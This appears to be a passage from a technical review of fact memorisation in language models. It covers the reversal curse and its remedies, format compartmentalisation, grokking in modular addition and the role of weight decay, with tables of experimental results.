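The label "shortcut" fits best when the training text states the facts outright. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals, LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on either plain statements or indirect text, then asked for the facts in reverse. It answered 52.5% of these questions correctly after training on plain statements and 97.5% after training on indirect text. Learning which words occur together was a shortcut here, because the model could have learned the facts in a more usable form.

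### Measuring correlation independently

Lu and colleagues infer a strong correlation from the model's successful guesses, then use it to explain those guesses. This is circular unless researchers can measure the correlation independently of the model's performance. An independent measure could also show that the explanation is wrong. For example, names predict longitudes equally well in samples of 100,000 and 200,000 companies. Correlation alone therefore cannot explain why longitudes were easier to memorise than credit numbers in the smaller sample and harder in the larger one.

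The obvious measure is the mutual information between the value and features of the name, but it depends on which features the researcher chooses. A list of place names and trades would miss the naming style that identified a Changsha department store as a sole proprietorship. Small samples also inflate the estimate. Suppose 10,000 companies have 100 place names and 100 equally common values, assigned at random. The true mutual information is zero, but each combination of place and value occurs only about once on average, so the observed counts give an estimate of about 0.8 bits. With a million companies, the estimate is below 0.01 bits.

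To avoid the inflated estimate, researchers could instead train a simple predictor on some companies and test it on others, as Zhong, Friedman and Chen did with words in names. A more powerful predictor would find more of the cues, but it would also be more like the language model. In the extreme case, researchers would learn only that two networks can guess the same facts.

A better solution is to set the correlation by design, as in the surname experiment described earlier. A similar experiment on memorisation would vary the strength of the cue and measure the model's recall of facts that contradict the cue. If the share it stored stayed the same as the cue grew stronger, the cue would be raising the memorisation rate only through correct guesses.

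Even a perfect measure of mutual information would not settle the matter, because a network may be unable to use the information.

### Redundant facts that take up extra space

Lu and colleagues trained models for 1,000 epochs to test whether they save space when some of the facts follow from others.

One experiment used reversed facts. A forward fact gives a company and asks for its registration number, credit number or representative, while a reversed fact gives one of these and asks for the company. A model with 41 million parameters was trained on 200,000 facts in each direction. When both directions concerned the same companies, the memorisation rate was less than half the rate for one direction alone. The rate was about as low when the two directions concerned different companies, so the overlap did not help. If the two sets had only shared a fixed amount of space, the rate should have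 fallen to about half, so they probably also interfered with each other.

Another experiment used differences, such as the gap between two companies' longitudes or founding dates. A model that has memorised both longitudes could calculate the gap, but learning 200,000 gaps took as much capacity as learning gaps between unrelated companies. This is weaker evidence of waste, because in a separate run a model of the same size memorised only 20.9% of 200,000 longitudes. At that rate, it would have memorised both longitudes for only about 4% of pairs. The model also had only three layers and had to answer without first writing out the two numbers.

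Learning either of two correlated attributes of the same company, such as its type and type code, did help the network learn the other. The linear theory explains the contrast with reversed facts. Both attributes depend on the company's name and follow the same pattern, so one mode can produce both. If the network outputs both values at once and they are equally strong, the mode's singular value is √2 times that of either alone. The network then learns the mode about 1.4 times as fast without using more hidden units. A reversed fact has a number as its input and a name as its output, so it needs a separate mode.

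### The reversal curse

The reversal curse, described earlier, is the same one-way learning in pretrained models. Berglund and colleagues tested it in both directions on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

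Paraphrasing the facts, adding other facts in both orders and enlarging the dataset did not help models reverse the facts they were trained on. Yet GPT-4 could reverse a statement that appeared in its prompt, so the problem lay in how models store facts rather than in their ability to reverse a statement.

Early explanations of the reversal curse focused on next-word prediction, which trains a model to produce later words from earlier ones and never the other way round. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) partly attributed the curse to this objective. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traced it to asymmetric weights in simplified models, where strengthening the connection from A to B does not strengthen the one from B to A.

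One remedy is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. Training models to predict hidden words also helps, but Coda-Forno and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 0% if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asks for. In these experiments, the model seems to have needed training to produce each answer.

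Some newer experiments succeeded without such practice. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, represented each entity by a single embedding instead of a name made of several tokens. They trained standard transformers on six relations and their inverses, with some facts in both directions and others in only one. On the missing directions, the models had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98. This is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1. The figures are slightly optimistic because they are the best test results reached during training.

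They suggest that real names cause trouble partly because a transformer represents an entity differently when reading its name and when predicting it. Names that overlap may also interfere with each other during learning. If α and β are the hidden activity for two names, a and b are the resulting representations, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, one training step on both changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

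The first term is the correction meant for a. The second is the correction meant for b, which affects a in proportion to the overlap αᵀβ. For two companies in Zhangjiajie, this overlap helps the model learn their longitudes but makes their registration numbers harder to learn.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used ordinary names and added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". The table uses a small example to show why these sentences can help. It gives the strength of each connection when the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob, and x is the reverse connection, which the model is never trained on.

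| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

In the simple transformer that Ma and colleagues analysed, gradient descent favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm here is

√(4 + (1 − x)²)

With the identity sentences, the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, so the model learns the reverse connection too. Without them, the entries on the diagonal are 0 and the nuclear norm is 1 + x, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model doesn't learn the reverse connection and shows the reversal curse. The full proof also includes the relation words and assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

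In practice the method worked only partly. A pretrained model with a billion parameters learned 100 invented couples and answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long. The wording also mattered. The model learned to reverse facts when trained on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", but not when trained on "The name of Alice is Alice" instead, although neither sentence adds any information.

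Early in training, the model also learned to copy the name in the question, answering, for example, that Bob's wife is Bob. It did this almost every time after a few steps, but only about 10% of the time by step 200. Copying is a shortcut in the strict sense because it fits some training sentences but gives wrong answers to the reversed questions.

### One fact stored in two formats

Models can also fail to connect two statements of the same fact when both state it in the same direction. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave models with 35 million parameters facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both.

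| Training text | Recall in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with a separate vocabulary for each | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with a shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

Accuracy on the questions was close to 100% whenever the model trained on them, so the questions seem to have taken up parameters that the biographies needed. The two formats did not share what they had in common. Separate vocabularies prevent the model from recognising that both formats use the same words, which should have made sharing hardest, yet recall was much lower with a shared vocabulary.

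Howe and Wingate also trained models on ordinary web text with several copies of the vocabulary. Each copy had its own token for "apple", for instance, but the text followed the same patterns in every copy. With eight copies, a model with 42 million parameters needed about five times as many steps to reach a given loss as it did with one. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers gave all copies of a word the same starting embedding, even though the copies could then change independently. So the network had enough capacity to share the patterns between copies, but ordinary training from random values did not produce that solution.

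These models were small. Most of the runs with copied vocabularies used only one random seed, though the pattern held across several model sizes. The biography results are averages over three seeds.

### Can usable correlation be predicted?

Defenders of the shortcut explanation can reply that a correlation counts only if it is in a form the network can use. This is reasonable, but it makes the explanation circular again if the only way to test whether the network can use a correlation is to check whether it did.

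The linear theory partly solves this problem, because researchers can check before training whether two facts share inputs and require the same pattern of outputs. This test correctly predicts the results for type and type code, and for reversed facts under ordinary training. But the data alone are not enough to make the prediction. In the experiment with copied embeddings, the text was the same in both runs, and only the starting values determined whether the network could share what it learned.

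A more general test would be to update a model slightly on one fact before the main training and record the change in the probability of a related fact. If a small step on "Zhangjiajie Tea" made the right longitude for "Zhangjiajie Foods" more likely, the model could already use the place name. Researchers could then predict the model's later success without first observing it. The prediction would be least reliable when the network has to build new features during training, as it does in modular addition.

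### When no single input is a cue

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, 50 and 60 give 13 when p = 97.

Neither number alone is a clue to the answer. If a is 50, the 97 possible values of b give 97 different remainders, so every answer is still equally likely. If Y is the answer and all pairs are equally common,

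I(Y; a) = I(Y; b) = 0

I(Y; a, b) = log₂ 97 ≈ 6.6 bits

The two numbers together completely determine the answer. Real identifiers contain similar dependencies. For instance, the last digit of an ISBN is a check digit calculated from a weighted sum of the other digits.

A linear network with one input unit for each possible value of a and b cannot learn the rule, because every entry of the correlation matrix linking inputs to answers is the same. A network with a non-linear hidden layer can learn it, but often only after a long delay. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

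*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical experiment. The network trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible pairs for p = 97, and the rest form the test set. It first memorises the training pairs, while its accuracy on the test pairs stays low. Much later, it begins to answer the test pairs correctly too. The delay disappears when a larger share of the pairs is used for training.

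The network solves the task by treating numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock, and adding their angles. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found signs of this solution before the networks generalised. Some networks were trained with so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40% on the task, but idealised versions built using the angles extracted from their weights scored 95.8%. This suggests that the useful structure can develop while a network is still memorising, and that grokking refines it.

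The right combination of angles predicts the answer, so the angles could be called cues. But the network had to create them during training, and measuring the correlation between the original inputs and the answer would not have revealed them.

Grokking also shows that a network can memorise its training data before it generalises. If researchers tested the network halfway through the delay, they would find a category with a memorisation rate of 100% and very low held-out accuracy. Later, the same category would score highly on both.

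### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers an influential explanation of the delay. A circuit is a part of the network that solves the task in a particular way. One circuit memorises the training pairs and another applies the rule. The memorising circuit develops faster, so it dominates at first. The rule circuit is more efficient, meaning it can achieve the same training loss with smaller weights.

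The difference in efficiency is plausible because a memorising circuit needs something extra for every training pair, while the same rule works for all of them. Once the training loss is low, the weights change mainly because of weight decay, which shrinks them all slightly at each step. This gradually favours the more efficient circuit, and test accuracy rises.

If weight decay drives the change, stronger weight decay should shorten the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this for p = 97, with ten runs at each setting:

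| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 | – |

Between weight decays of 0.1 and 1.0, the time fell roughly as the theory predicts. At 2.0 and above, the pressure towards small weights was apparently too strong for the network to learn the task reliably. The failures at 0.01 are less conclusive because those runs may have ended too early. Their weights had begun to shrink, and if the time is inversely proportional to weight decay, they would have needed over 100,000 steps.

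Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a similar law exactly for linear models. When weight decay is weak, the time to generalise is proportional to

(1 − β) / (ηλ)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and β is the momentum, which controls how much each update carries over from earlier ones. The delay in modular addition followed the same scaling.

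Other recent work shows that grokking does not require weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking in modular arithmetic without weight decay and with weights that grew throughout training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also finds delayed generalisation without weight decay in a theoretical model, where regularisation affects how long the delay lasts and whether the model reaches a given test accuracy.

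These results rule out shrinking weights as a general explanation of grokking. They are weaker evidence against the idea that rule circuits are more efficient, meaning that they reach the same loss with smaller weights. Without weight decay, cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the weights even after every training answer is correct, so growing weights do not show which circuit is more efficient. But if efficiency explains grokking in these cases, something other than weight decay must favour the efficient circuit. As of October 2026, weight decay appears to control the timing of grokking in many standard experiments, but researchers have not agreed on a cause for all cases.

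Nobody has shown that grokking plays a part in Lu and colleagues' results. Most of their attributes seem to have simpler cues, and modular addition follows an exact rule, unlike longitudes and legal representatives. Grokking is still relevant because it shows that a low correlation between single inputs and the answer does not rule out a pattern in a category that a network can learn.

### Facts with no cue

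The correlation between input and output does not explain how a network stores facts that have no usable pattern, or how many epochs it needs to do so. For example, it does not explain why one of Lu and colleagues' models memorised more representatives' names than credit numbers, since a company's name is a poor guide to both. Some personal names are common, which may have made them easier to memorise.

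The similarity of the keys may also affect how fast a network stores such facts. Suppose that 100 companies have names of equal overall strength, and that any two names share a fraction c of their features. In a kernel table of these similarities, each name has a similarity of 1 with itself and c with every other name. The eigenvalue is 1 + 99c for a value that all the companies share and 1 − c for any pattern of differences between them. As before, learning speed is proportional to the eigenvalue, so the network learns these differences more slowly when the names are more similar.

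| Share of features in common (c) | Time to learn a shared value | Time to learn unique values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 |

The similarity between overlapping names could therefore contribute to the pattern in Lu and colleagues' chart without any link between a name and its registration number.

Researchers could test this by replacing each company's name with a random code of the same length. Longitudes should become harder to memorise, because the codes contain no place names. Registration numbers should become easier to memorise if overlapping names had been slowing the model down. If their memorisation rate and learning speed stayed the same, overlapping names would not explain why they are hard to memorise.
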